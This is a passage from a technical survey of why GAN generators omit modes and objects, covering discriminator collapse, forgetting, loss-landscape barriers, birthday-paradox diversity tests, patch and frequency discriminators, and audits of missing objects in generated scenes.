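In one of their examples, the real means are −2 and 2, the generated means are −1 and 2.5, and one of the discriminator's intervals runs from −1 to 0.2. Real data are more common than generated data around −2, so the best discriminator would cover that region. But at −1, the generated density is about 0.20 and the real density about 0.12, so the left edge moves right, away from −2. The generated density is also higher at 0.2, so the right edge moves left. The interval shrinks to zero width, and extra discriminator steps only make this happen sooner. After that, it contributes nothing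 to the generator's gradient and can never reopen.

The discriminator in Li and colleagues' model can check the feature, but training removes the check. This differs from the problem in Arora and colleagues' theorem, where the discriminator is too small. Li and colleagues proved that training succeeds with an optimal discriminator, but their evidence that gradient steps fail comes from simulations. Neural networks also don't have the intervals that can close permanently in this model, and Li and colleagues left open what discriminator collapse would look like in larger systems.

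### Features that the discriminator stops checking

A discriminator can also lose its ability to check for a feature because the generator has learned to reproduce it. Suppose the generator learns to draw people convincingly and at the right rate. The presence of people then no longer helps the discriminator separate real images from generated ones. Nothing in the discriminator's loss preserves its ability to detect people, so later updates may overwrite it. The generator could then omit people without increasing its loss until the discriminator learned to detect them again.

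Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill when a network trains on something new. In a GAN, the real data stay the same but the generated images keep changing, so the discriminator faces a sequence of different tasks. Thanh-Tung and Tran found that the amount of forgetting depends on how much successive tasks differ. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) links forgetting to the cycling that Metz and colleagues observed. The discriminator learns to give lower scores to a mode the generator overproduces, and the generator moves to another. Once the discriminator can no longer recognise the earlier images, the generator can return to the old mode.

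*Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (Chen, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that tested for forgetting. In the first, they trained an ordinary classifier to separate one CIFAR-10 class from the other nine, and switched to a different class every 1,000 iterations. Accuracy fell sharply at each switch. When the cycle began again after 10,000 iterations, the classifier did no better than it had the first time, so it had kept nothing useful.

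The second experiment used a GAN trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Every 100,000 iterations, Chen, Lucic and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could identify a photograph's class from the discriminator's final layer. Accuracy rose, then fell after 500,000 iterations, at about the time that image quality worsened. The discriminator had evidently acquired information about the classes and then lost it.

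As a remedy, they gave the discriminator a second task that does not depend on the generator's current images. It had to tell whether a real photograph was upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. After a million iterations, the classifier reached 38.3% accuracy using this discriminator's final layer, compared with 7.4% for the standard one. In larger training runs, the average FID was 23.6 with the rotation task and 71.6 without it, and the runs without it varied greatly because some collapsed.

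This is the best evidence for forgetting in a large image model, but it only partly supports forgetting as a cause of omissions. The discriminator lost class information as image quality declined, and either could have caused the other. The rotation task also changed the generator's loss to reward images whose rotation the discriminator could identify, so the improvement may not come only from the discriminator forgetting less. Chen, Lucic and colleagues measured FID and classification accuracy, not which classes or objects were missing.

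### Barriers between a collapsed generator and a complete one

Even with an optimal discriminator, the generator may have to produce worse images on the way to a missing mode. In practice, an update moves individual images through pixel space, and the images between two modes may not look like photographs. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) points out that Goodfellow and colleagues' theory instead treats the generator as if it could adjust the frequency of each image directly. Such a generator could smoothly reduce the share of empty churches and increase the share of churches with people.

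The smallest case has two real images and two generated ones. Sun and colleagues calculated the value of the game, which the generator tries to minimize, against an unrestricted discriminator. They compared the ordinary loss with a relativistic pairing loss, which depends only on the difference between each generated image's score and the score of the real image paired with it.

| Position of the two generated images | Ordinary loss | Paired loss |
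|---|---|---|
| Neither matches a real image | 0 | 0 |
| Both match A | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One matches A, the other matches nothing | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| One matches A, the other matches B | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Under the ordinary loss, a generator that produces A twice must see its loss rise from −0.477 to −0.347 before it can fall to −0.693. The loss rises because as soon as one copy moves away from A, it matches no real image and the discriminator scores it 0. The same penalty gave smeared figures a higher loss than empty churches, though here the generator could eventually draw the missing image. Under the paired loss, moving the second copy away from A doesn't raise the loss.

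Sun and colleagues proved that the pattern holds for any number $n$ of distinct real images and $n$ generated ones. With the ordinary loss, every arrangement that places all the generated images on real ones but repeats at least one real image is a local minimum, where any small change increases the loss. There are $n^n-n!$ of these, or about 9.996 billion for ten images. With the paired loss, every arrangement can reach the complete one by a path along which the loss never increases. Both results carry over to neural networks if the networks are flexible enough to follow any such path.

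A path along which the loss never rises can still be flat. In the two-image case, the paired loss stays at −0.347 from A until it reaches B, where it drops, so its gradient doesn't indicate which way to go. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find the path. The theorem also treats each training image as a separate mode. A generator that drew people at exactly the right rate but repeated one photograph would be in one of the billions of bad minima, so we can infer little about missing objects from the number of those minima.

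Sun and colleagues looked for the predicted trap in a small experiment with clusters at 0 and 4. After 2,800 iterations with the ordinary loss, the generated points were all near 0. The discriminator's output was about ⅓ there and 1 at the missing cluster, as the theory predicts for a collapsed generator, and its loss was close to the predicted 0.48. The generator eventually escaped. With the paired loss, it escaped after about 800 iterations, roughly three times as fast, and wider networks sped up the escape under both losses. The trap therefore occurs in real training, at least for small networks, but it isn't necessarily permanent.

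Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the paired loss does not always converge. Penalising steep slopes in the discriminator's score restores convergence, but their proof applies only if training starts close to a generator that already omits nothing. In practice, a generator trained with the penalised paired loss covered all 1,000 StackedMNIST modes, compared with 693 for an ordinary loss with the same penalties. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) gives a similar local guarantee for a toy GAN, using an extra loss that keeps the generator close to a slowly updated copy of itself. Neither guarantee shows that a generator with a missing mode would recover it, because both concern oscillation around a solution.

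### Losing variety without a discriminator

*Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) studies training in a GAN simple enough to solve exactly. The discriminator's contribution to the loss is half the squared length of an example's projection onto a set of learned directions. Its average therefore depends only on second moments, the average products of pairs of coordinates. This discriminator can't distinguish two distributions with the same second moments, even if one of them lacks a mode. Training is tractable in this model because the discriminator leaves most features unchecked, so the model can't show how a discriminator comes to ignore a feature it could have detected.

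Other solvable models lose variety without a discriminator. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) derives equations for how a two-layer denoising network trains and finds a loss of diversity much like mode collapse. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) attributes several kinds of collapse to training's bias towards low-rank solutions, which use only a few independent directions of variation. Training may favour such a solution even when the model could represent the whole distribution. Neither result has been shown to hold for GANs, but if a similar bias affects their generators, some omissions would remain even if the discriminator checked every feature.

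## Controlled experiments: limiting what the discriminator can see

If a generator leaves something out because the discriminator doesn't check for it, then removing a check should produce a new omission, and adding the missing check should correct an existing one. Researchers have tested this by shrinking the discriminator, letting it judge only small parts of an image, hiding the generator's input from it, and changing how it handles fine detail. Most of these experiments keep the generator's design fixed.

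### Counting distinct images with the birthday test

Testing whether trained generators produce as few distinct images as the capacity theorem allows requires counting those images, but nobody can search hundreds of thousands of faces for repeats. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, avoided this search by using the birthday paradox. Among only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs.

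Suppose a generator produces $N$ distinct images, all equally often. The chance that a batch of $s$ images contains no repeat is

$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)\left(1-\frac2N\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{s-1}{N}\right)\approx e^{-s^2/2N}$$

This equals one half when $N \approx 0.72\,s^2$. If half of all batches of 400 contain a repeat, the generator has about 115,000 distinct images. Arora and Zhang use the rounder estimate $s^2$, which gives 160,000.

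Generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates:

1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Pick out the 20 most similar pairs automatically. For faces, Arora and Zhang compared pixel values, and for CIFAR-10 they compared features from a trained classifier.
3. Look at the 20 pairs and decide whether any of them is a duplicate.
4. Repeat with new batches to find the size at which half of them contain a duplicate.

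*Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, also from 2017, points out that the visual check rules out false positives. The automatic step can still miss duplicates, but that only makes the estimate too high, so the result is an upper bound.

The bound depends on the images being about equally common, because the test only measures how likely two random outputs are to match. A generator that makes one particular image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself would produce a duplicate in about 61% of batches of 20, even if it could make billions of images. Arora and Zhang also count this kind of concentration as a failure of training, which seems fair.

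Arora and Zhang applied the test to generators trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, batches of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time. Batches of 640 did so 90% of the time, which by the same formula implies about 89,000 distinct faces, fairly close to the estimate from the smaller batches. That is fewer faces than the training set contains, but the duplicates differed from their nearest training photographs, so the generator had not memorised the set. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better. ALI, a GAN that also trains an encoder from images back to random numbers, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates half the time, which implies roughly 720,000 faces. Its discriminator was about the same size as DCGAN's, so discriminator size can't be the only thing that affects diversity.

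The CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence for the same point. A single GAN that took the class as an input needed batches of 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but only 50 for cars and frogs. These batch sizes correspond to about 180,000 distinct aeroplanes and 1,800 distinct cars, although CIFAR-10 has 6,000 photographs of each. The same networks generated both classes, so the hundredfold difference must come from the classes, how training went, or the similarity measure.

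### Changing the discriminator's size

Arora and Zhang then trained a series of DCGANs that differed only in the width of the discriminator's layers. The narrowest discriminator had 16 channels in its first layer and the widest had 128, which made the widest about 64 times larger overall. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. In the proportional range, doubling the width would quadruple the number of distinct faces and double the batch size needed to find a duplicate. They suggest that the growth stopped because width alone no longer added useful capacity, and that the depth might have to change as well.

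The capacity theorem would lead us to expect this pattern. But the theorem gives a number of images that is enough to fool a discriminator, and a generator may fail with fewer for other reasons. A larger discriminator also learns at a different pace, and the unrolling results show that size isn't the only limit. Arora and Zhang call the experiment "a crude first test" and want others to repeat it more thoroughly.

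The test also can't identify what is missing. A generator with 100,000 varied faces and one with 100,000 faces without glasses would get the same result. StackedMNIST is more informative here because its modes are labeled, so the missing ones can be identified. Metz and colleagues report that GANs of reasonable size covered all 1,000 digit combinations with ordinary training, whereas their GANs with shrunken discriminators missed hundreds.

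Larger discriminators don't always help. *Private GANs, Revisited* (2023) kept a generator of 2.27 million parameters fixed and varied the discriminator from 0.44 million to 3.86 million on single handwritten digits. In ordinary training, the larger discriminators gave a better FID early on, but a downstream classifier ended up slightly less accurate with their digits. Neither measure counts omissions, but the result is a reason not to assume that Arora and Zhang's trend continues indefinitely as discriminators grow.

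Later comparisons of birthday tests need care. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced the human judge with a face-recognition network and reported a diversity of three times the training set size, compared with 0.8 times for DCGAN. But its training set had 20,000 faces and DCGAN's had 200,000, so the estimates are about 60,000 distinct faces for its model, at a higher resolution, and 160,000 for DCGAN.

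### Changing the area that the discriminator judges

A discriminator can have many parameters and still judge only small regions of an image. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) introduced pix2pix, a system that turns one kind of image into another. Its discriminator scores every square patch of a fixed size as real or generated and averages the scores. Two pixels that never fall in the same patch can't jointly affect any patch's score, so the discriminator doesn't check whether distant parts of the image fit together.

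Isola and colleagues varied the patch size on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with maps that label each pixel as road, car, person and so on. The generator had to produce a photograph from its label map. It had a second loss, called L1, which measures the average difference between its pixels and those of the real photograph. To score the results, they used a network trained on real street scenes to label the generated images, then compared its labels with the original map.

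| Region judged | Approximate weights in the discriminator | Pixels labelled correctly | Average over classes | Visible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (L1 loss only) | – | 0.42 | 0.15 | Blurred and greyish |
| 1×1 pixel | 9,000 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Stronger colours, still blurred |
| 16×16 | 140,000 | 0.65 | 0.21 | Sharp, with repeated tiles |
| 70×70 | 2.8 million | 0.66 | 0.23 | Sharp, with less tiling |
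| Whole image | 11 million | 0.42 | 0.16 | Similar to 70×70 by eye |
| Real photographs | – | 0.80 | 0.26 | – |

The faults in images trained with smaller discriminators match what each discriminator could not check. A discriminator that judges single pixels can learn which colours are common but cannot detect edges. It turned a bus red where the L1 loss alone had left it grey, but the picture stayed just as blurred. The 16×16 discriminator made the images sharp but let patterns repeat at distances greater than 16 pixels, and the 70×70 version reduced this tiling.

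Isola and colleagues increased the patch size by adding layers, so the discriminators with larger patches also had many more weights (the counts in the table follow from their layer lists). This extra capacity could explain part of the gain from 1×1 to 16×16, but it explains less of the other results. From 16×16 to 70×70, the number of weights rose twentyfold and the scores hardly changed. The whole-image discriminator had the most weights and could in principle check everything, yet it scored worse than the 70×70 discriminator and about as badly as having no discriminator. Isola and colleagues think it may have been harder to train.

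The experiment is limited as evidence about omissions in two ways. The labelling score drops whether a pedestrian is missing or badly drawn. The generator's input also shows where each object belongs, and an L1 loss penalizes wrong pixels, so the discriminator isn't the only thing that pushes the generator to draw the pedestrian.

The 70×70 design became a common choice. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) adopted it because it needs fewer parameters than a whole-image discriminator and works on images of any size. Thalhammer, Ilg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Interpolation of Detector Gaps in Photon-Counting X-Ray Imaging*, still use it to fill in the strips between the tiles of an X-ray detector. A shift in average brightness too small to notice can leave rings in the reconstructed scan, and they warn that adversarial and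 pixel-wise losses alone can fail to prevent such shifts. A slight offset remained even with a discriminator that judged the whole training image. Adding loss terms for the average brightness and the spread of brightness values roughly halved the offset.

### Hiding the generator's input

Isola and colleagues ran another comparison that is easier to interpret because it removed one check completely. The pix2pix discriminator normally receives both the label map and the photograph, so it can judge whether they match. In this comparison, it received only the photograph and could judge only whether it looked real.

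Without the L1 loss, and with a discriminator that could not see the label map, the generator produced nearly the same street scene whatever map it received. Only 22% of pixels matched their labels, against 57% when the discriminator could see the map. The generator had the same design and input in both versions, so it was able to use the map but learned to omit everything in it that distinguishes one street from another.

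Adding the L1 loss almost closed the gap, to 64% without the map and 66% with it. The L1 loss compares each output with the photograph paired with its map, so it penalises mismatches that the discriminator can no longer detect. A generator can therefore keep a feature that the discriminator does not detect, if another loss depends on that feature.

Every version also omitted variety. Many photographs could fit the same street layout, but pix2pix produces almost the same one each time. When Isola and colleagues supplied random numbers to encourage variety, the generator learned to ignore them. Cityscapes has one photograph for each label map and the discriminator scores one output at a time, so neither loss directly rewards varied outputs for the same layout.

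### Fine detail and the discriminator's downsampling

One can describe an image as a sum of wave patterns. Gradual changes, such as the shading of a wall, have low spatial frequencies, while hair, fabric and sharp edges need high ones. Simple classifiers can often tell GAN images from photographs by the strength of their high frequencies alone. Some of the difference comes from faint texture that GANs omit, and some comes from several GANs producing too much at the very highest frequencies.

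Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SSD-GAN*, attribute the generator's missing fine detail to the discriminator. Most discriminators shrink the image several times before scoring it, which can erase fine patterns. If a row of pixels alternates between black and white, averaging neighbours in pairs turns it uniform grey, and keeping every other pixel turns it all black or all white. Chen and colleagues argue that the generator then has no incentive to reproduce the pattern.

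Researchers tested whether the discriminator of StyleGAN, a well-known face generator, responds to high frequencies. They took 1,000 real photographs, changed the strength of various high-frequency bands and compared the discriminator's average scores. The averages stayed roughly the same unless the altered band was wide. This is direct evidence that the discriminator fails to check narrow bands of high frequencies, although an average can hide changes that cancel out between images.

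In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues used only one real image, a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard. An ordinary GAN failed to reproduce it after 10,000 iterations. The same generator succeeded when they added a frequency check to the discriminator, so it had already been capable of drawing the pattern.

The downsampling argument is not fully conclusive, because downsampling makes fine detail harder to check but not impossible. A discriminator applies learned filters before it shrinks anything, and a filter that responds to a checkerboard produces alternating positive and negative values. The next operation sets the negative values to zero, which leaves a positive average, so later layers could still detect the checkerboard.

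Chen and colleagues' remedy is a second classifier, which receives only the average strength of each frequency in an image. If $C$ is its score and $D$ the ordinary score, the combined score is $\lambda D + (1-\lambda)C$, with $\lambda$ set to ½. They found that gradients from $C$ made training worse, so they blocked them, and the generator's gradient became

$$-\frac{1}{D(x)+\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}C}\;\nabla_x D(x)\cdot\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial\theta}$$

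The frequency classifier changes only the size of the update, and the ordinary discriminator still determines its direction. With $D = 0.2$, an image with poor frequencies ($C = 0.1$) gets a weight of 3.3, and one with good frequencies ($C = 0.9$) gets 0.9. If the discriminator did not respond to fine detail, its gradient for that detail would be zero, and a larger weight would leave it at zero. Reweighting can therefore work only if the discriminator already responds a little to fine detail, or learns to respond because its own updates also put more weight on the difficult images.

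With this change, StyleGAN's FID on a set of 70,000 faces improved from 4.40 to 4.06, and the frequencies of its images moved closer to the real ones. An older GAN's FID on bedrooms improved from 25.87 to 15.17. But giving a discriminator access to a feature doesn't guarantee that it will check the feature usefully. When Chen and colleagues tried a form of downsampling that keeps all the high-frequency information, the FID on bedrooms worsened to 148.05. They suspect the discriminator struggled to learn anything meaningful from so much detail and noise.

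### Separating the generator's share from the discriminator's

Other researchers had traced the same frequency errors to the generator, which has to enlarge a small grid of values into a full image. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested the generator and discriminator separately. They used small photographs of faces and artificial images with two equally strong bands of frequencies, one low and one high. The artificial images help distinguish the effects of frequency and strength, which are hard to separate in natural photographs because the high frequencies are also the faintest.

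To test the generator, Schwarz and colleagues removed the discriminator and trained the network to reproduce ten images under a direct pixel-by-pixel loss. The result depended on how the generator enlarged its grid. With bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, it had trouble learning the high band throughout training. When it copied the nearest value instead, it learned the high band, but late. When it inserted zeros between values, it learned both bands at about the same speed but left a checkerboard pattern, which disappeared after they added a loss on the frequencies. Some generators are therefore biased against fine detail, while others can produce it if the loss penalizes its absence.

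The discriminator experiment removed the generator and changed the pixels of ten images directly, using only the discriminator's gradients. Low and high frequency bands appeared at about the same pace with every kind of downsampling tested, so the discriminator could check high frequencies. It did badly on faint frequencies, whether high or low. Downsampling also left visible artefacts in the images, and a discriminator without downsampling gave more accurate reconstructions.

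This partly corrects Chen and colleagues' account. The discriminator checks fine detail in photographs poorly because that detail is mostly faint and contributes little to the image. It would detect a strong pattern at the same frequency.

Schwarz and colleagues then compared remedies in full GAN training. They measured how accurately a classifier that uses only frequencies could tell generated images from real ones, where guessing would give 50%.

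| Discriminator | Faces: detected | Faces: FID | Cats: detected | Cats: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% | 31.0 | 88% | 106.1 |
| Trained on wavelets, which separate frequencies | 73% | 39.8 | 74% | 122.5 |
| With SSD-GAN's weighting | 73% | 33.7 | 77% | 119.3 |
| With a second discriminator for frequencies | 62% | 31.0 | 62% | 114.6 |

SSD-GAN's weighting did little for the faces and made the FID worse on both sets, although Chen and colleagues had reported gains with other networks. The second discriminator, proposed earlier by Jung and Keuper, passes its own gradients to the generator and reduced the frequency errors the most. But very different pictures can have the same average strength at each frequency, so a generator can pass this check without drawing better images. When Schwarz and colleagues added the second discriminator to StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, detection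 of generated dogs fell from 92% to 66%, but their FID rose from 7.4 to 12.1. On large faces, detection fell only from 99% to 94%.

*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) reaches nearly the opposite view of the discriminator. It found that a trained discriminator classified an image the same way when given only its high frequencies, and concluded that the discriminator used them as a shortcut. The generator may then improve its score by changing fine detail while larger structures stay wrong. Filtering high frequencies out of both real and generated images during training improved the low frequencies and, according to the paper, did not harm the high ones.

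That last result complicates a simple causal claim, since hiding fine detail from the discriminator should have made that detail worse in the generated images. Perhaps the finest detail depended mostly on how the generator enlarged images. The shortcut is compatible with Schwarz and colleagues' findings if the generated images contained strong high-frequency artefacts, which a discriminator can easily detect. It also suggests how a large enough discriminator could still fail to check for people. If some artefact already separates nearly all generated images from real ones, the discriminator gains little by learning anything else.

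### Gaps that independently trained GANs share

The experiments so far deliberately restrict the discriminator. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, looked for what ordinary discriminators miss. They trained a set of StyleGAN2 generators on the same faces from different random starts. They then trained separate classifiers to tell real faces from the output of 15 finished generators, and tested the classifiers on generators not used in training. A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reached 99% accuracy. The independently trained generators therefore shared telltale features that their own discriminators had failed to remove. The overlap was incomplete, since a classifier trained on a single generator did not transfer reliably to others.

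Pathak and Dufour then trained new generators with one of these classifiers, $C$, added to the loss:

$$-\big[\log D(G(z)) + 0.001\,\log C(G(z))\big]$$

The classifier stayed fixed while the discriminator $D$ trained as usual. Even with this tiny weight, the new generators quickly learned to fool $C$, and also fooled other ResNet-50 classifiers trained on different generators. The FID hardly changed, from 37.0 to 36.6. Pathak and Dufour could even convert a finished generator by briefly continuing its training with the extra term. StyleGAN2 could thus have avoided the missed features, but kept them because its loss did not penalize them.

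The success did not carry over to classifiers of a different design, as the share of generated images that unseen classifiers still detected shows:

| Unseen classifier | Generator trained to fool ResNet-50 | Generator trained to fool Inception-v3 | Generator trained to fool MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

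The features a network checks depend on its architecture as well as its size. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 have similar numbers of parameters, 23.5 and 21.8 million, but evidently rely on largely different features. MobileNetV2 has only 2.3 million parameters, and two copies of it often learned different features. Among ten copies, six formed a group in which a generator that fooled one usually fooled the others, but generators trained against two copies outside the group fooled none of the six. Pathak and Dufour suggest that each small network learns only some of the available features. This fits their observation that generators could reliably fool a new MobileNetV2 copy only after training against several at once.

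The gaps also changed when generators were trained to close them. Pathak and Dufour repeated the procedure for five rounds, and each new set of generators had to fool one ResNet-50 classifier from each earlier round. The generators succeeded every time, but new classifiers could always detect their images, with accuracy falling only from 99% to 86%. Within a round, independently trained generators again shared most of their telltale features. When generators had to fool only the most recent classifier, they alternated between two sets of features, and the classifier from two rounds earlier could detect their images again. This resembles the cycling between modes that Metz and colleagues described.

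It is unclear how many of these features are omissions. The classifiers' outputs don't show what they are based on, which could be a missing kind of face or a faint pattern that shouldn't be there. The steady FID suggests that the generators made small changes and did not start producing whole groups of faces they had left out before.

Pathak and Dufour also ran the experiment with a small DCGAN on handwritten digits, where the extra classifier made the results worse. The generator learned to fool the classifier in its loss only when that classifier had a large weight, and it never fooled others trained the same way. As the weight increased, the output collapsed from a range of digits to nearly identical marks. A likely reason is that this generator could not draw most digits well enough to pass the added check, so it lowered its loss by no longer producing them.

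## Audits of trained generators: which objects and groups are missing

Bau and colleagues looked for what generators omit by counting the objects in generated bedrooms and churches. This is more direct than using a classifier, which can detect a generator's images without showing what they lack. Other researchers have tested for missing classes of image or counted generated faces by sex and race. These audits show fairly reliably what trained generators leave out, but they provide much less evidence of why.

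### Counting objects in generated scenes

Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image with one of 336 classes, such as bed, curtain or person. They ran it on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones from LSUN, a large collection of scene photographs, and recorded the area each class covered. If curtains cover 5% of the average real bedroom and 2% of the average generated one, the generator draws too few curtains or makes them too small.

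They summarised the differences in a single number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD):

$$\mathrm{FSD}=\|\mu_g-\mu_t\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ list the average area of each class in the generated and real images. The matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ record how much each area varies from image to image and which classes tend to appear together. The first term grows when the generator draws too much or too little of something. The second grows when the variation is wrong, even if the average is right, as when every room has a small lamp instead of some rooms having large ones. FID uses the same formula with image-classifier features in place of object areas, so unlike the FSD, it can't be traced back to named objects.

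| Compared with real bedrooms | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, whose discriminator estimates the Wasserstein distance | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN, which adds layers during training to reach higher resolutions | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second random sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

The last row is a control that compares two samples of 10,000 real bedrooms, which differ slightly by chance. StyleGAN's score is about four times the control's. For churches, the control gave 2.57.

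WGAN-GP generated too little of even the main bedroom furnishings, including beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the real bedrooms on these but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. The Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars, fences, palm trees and signboards, and Bau and colleagues found too much earth, river and rock in their place. Other Progressive GANs generated too few chairs in kitchens and coffee tables in living rooms.

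Rarity can't fully explain which objects go missing. Bau and colleagues note that the church generator neglects people even though they are more common in the photographs than some other classes, such as fountains. How hard an object is to draw probably matters too, as the calculation for a generator that can only draw smeared figures suggests.

The bedroom scores also suggest that the generator's design matters. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (Grissom, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes StyleGAN as a Progressive GAN with a redesigned generator. If the rest of the training was similar, most of the improvement from 85.2 to 22.6 came from the generator. But Bau and colleagues compared finished models, which may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one network at a time.

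The FSD is not very sensitive to small objects. Its first term squares the differences in area, so a class that falls short by 1% of the image adds only a hundredth as much to that term as one that falls short by 10%. A generator could therefore improve its score considerably by correcting its beds and walls while still leaving out every person. The class-by-class counts are more informative, but a distortion will look like an omission if the generator draws a person so badly that the segmentation network labels the figure as something else.

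### Reconstructing photographs that contain the missing objects

To find out what happens to the missing objects, Bau and colleagues used inversion on photographs that contained them. The idea came from a problem with GANPaint, a tool for editing photographs with a GAN. Bau recalls in MIT News' *Visualizing an AI model's blind spots* that the team had been trying to reduce a numerical reconstruction error, and that when they looked at the images, they saw that people were disappearing selectively.

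For a small generator of five layers, gradient descent can adjust random input numbers until the output matches the photograph. On the 15-layer Progressive GAN, this method failed even for images that the same generator had produced. A failed reconstruction would therefore not show that the generator is unable to draw an image, because the search might have missed the right input.

Bau and colleagues made the problem easier by splitting the generator into its early layers, $g_1$ to $g_n$, and its later layers, $G_f$. In normal use, $G_f$ receives only the internal states the early layers produce. On its own, it can start from any internal state $r$, so it can generate every image the whole generator can, and possibly more. If no $r$ makes $G_f$ generate a given photograph, the whole generator can't generate it either.

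Layer inversion searches for the best internal state as follows:

1. For each layer, train a small network to recover the layer's input from its output, using images that the generator made.
2. Join these small networks into one network $E$, which estimates the random numbers behind an image, and train it a little further as a whole.
3. Give $E$ a real photograph $x$, and run its estimate $z_0$ through the generator's early layers to get a starting state.
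4. Add a small adjustment $\delta_i$ at each early layer, which gives the state $r=\delta_n+g_n(\cdots(\delta_1+g_1(z_0)))$, and choose the adjustments that minimise

$$\ell\big(x,\,G_f(r)\big)+\lambda\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2$$

5. Segment the photograph and its reconstruction, and compare the objects in them.

The loss $\ell$ combines differences in pixels and in an image classifier's features. The second term of the objective penalises large adjustments, which keeps the search close to states that the early layers might produce. The full method reconstructed a sample of 100 generated images with over 99% accuracy.

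When the generator reconstructed real photographs, the objects that were underrepresented in the segmentation counts tended to disappear. Large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence vanished from images of churches. The rest of the scene usually remained plausible, so Bau and colleagues concluded that the generator omitted these objects rather than distorting them.

Omitted objects sometimes left traces. MIT News describes a reconstruction in which a newly married couple on the church steps had vanished but left a texture like a wedding dress on the door. Hendrik Strobelt, one of Bau's co-authors, said that people sometimes turned into bushes. This can happen because the search for a matching image tries to reproduce the photograph's colours with whatever the generator can draw. Similarly, the bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something that looked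 like a bed with a white sheet.

### What a failed reconstruction proves

The argument about the later layers is logically sound, but it requires that no internal state can produce the photograph. The search did not establish this, because it started at $E$'s estimate and penalized states far from it. $E$ was trained only on generated images, so if the generator rarely drew people, $E$ had few examples of them and its estimate would probably be a scene without people. A state that produces the missing person might exist but be too far from that estimate for the search to find.

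The accuracy test doesn't remove this doubt, because it used generated images, for which an exact solution exists and $E$ has learned from similar images. The test shows only that the search succeeds in the easiest cases, so Bau and colleagues go somewhat too far when they infer that a large error on a photograph must come from the generator.

Other evidence still makes a real gap likely. The search recovered buildings and large-scale layout from photographs that the generator had never seen, so it worked reasonably well outside the generator's own images. It failed selectively, on the classes that were also scarce in the segmentation counts, which don't depend on inversion. The missing figures were also often large, so they can't be missing merely because they added little to the loss.

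Even a perfect inversion would describe only the finished generator. Metz and colleagues' unrolling experiment showed that different training can improve the reconstructions without changing the generator's design.

MIT News reports that Bau and colleagues suspected the objects were missing because of "machine laziness", meaning that it may be easier for a GAN to concentrate on buildings and landscapes than on people and cars. Their paper leaves the cause open because it doesn't examine the discriminator's scores or the generator's earlier outputs.

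### Removing windows on purpose

One experiment shows how easily a generated scene can lose an object and still look coherent. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) trained a DCGAN on about three million bedroom photographs and then tried to stop it from generating windows.

Radford and colleagues generated 150 images of bedrooms and drew boxes by hand around 52 windows. They then fitted a simple classifier to predict whether a location was inside a window from the activations in one of the generator's last layers. About 200 of the layer's feature maps, each of which records where one learned pattern occurs, had positive weights in this classifier. They generated new bedrooms with these maps set to zero everywhere, and again from the same random numbers with the maps unchanged.

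Most of the windows disappeared, replaced by wall in some images and by a door or mirror in others. The layout of the room stayed similar, although Radford and colleagues noted that image quality fell.

A bedroom without a window, like a church without people, can look plausible on its own. But Radford and colleagues removed the windows after training and did not report how the discriminator scored the altered images. Their experiment therefore shows that a scene can remain plausible when an object is missing. It does not show whether the discriminator would have detected the omission, either from the lower image quality or from the shortage of windows across many images.

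### How recall can miss an omission

Counting objects requires a network that can recognise them. Recall is more general because it compares image features and needs no list of classes. The usual procedure passes real and generated images through a fixed network, such as the Inception classifier, and treats each image's features as a point. It then draws a sphere around each generated point, reaching to the $k$-th nearest other generated point. Recall is the share of real points inside at least one sphere.

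The spheres can be far too large. Suppose the generated points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and $k$ is 1. The sphere around 10 must reach 3, so its radius is 7 and it also extends to 17. A group of real images at 15 then counts as covered, although the nearest generated image is 5 units away. One odd image in an otherwise empty region can therefore make a missing mode count as covered, and a larger $k$ makes the spheres even larger.

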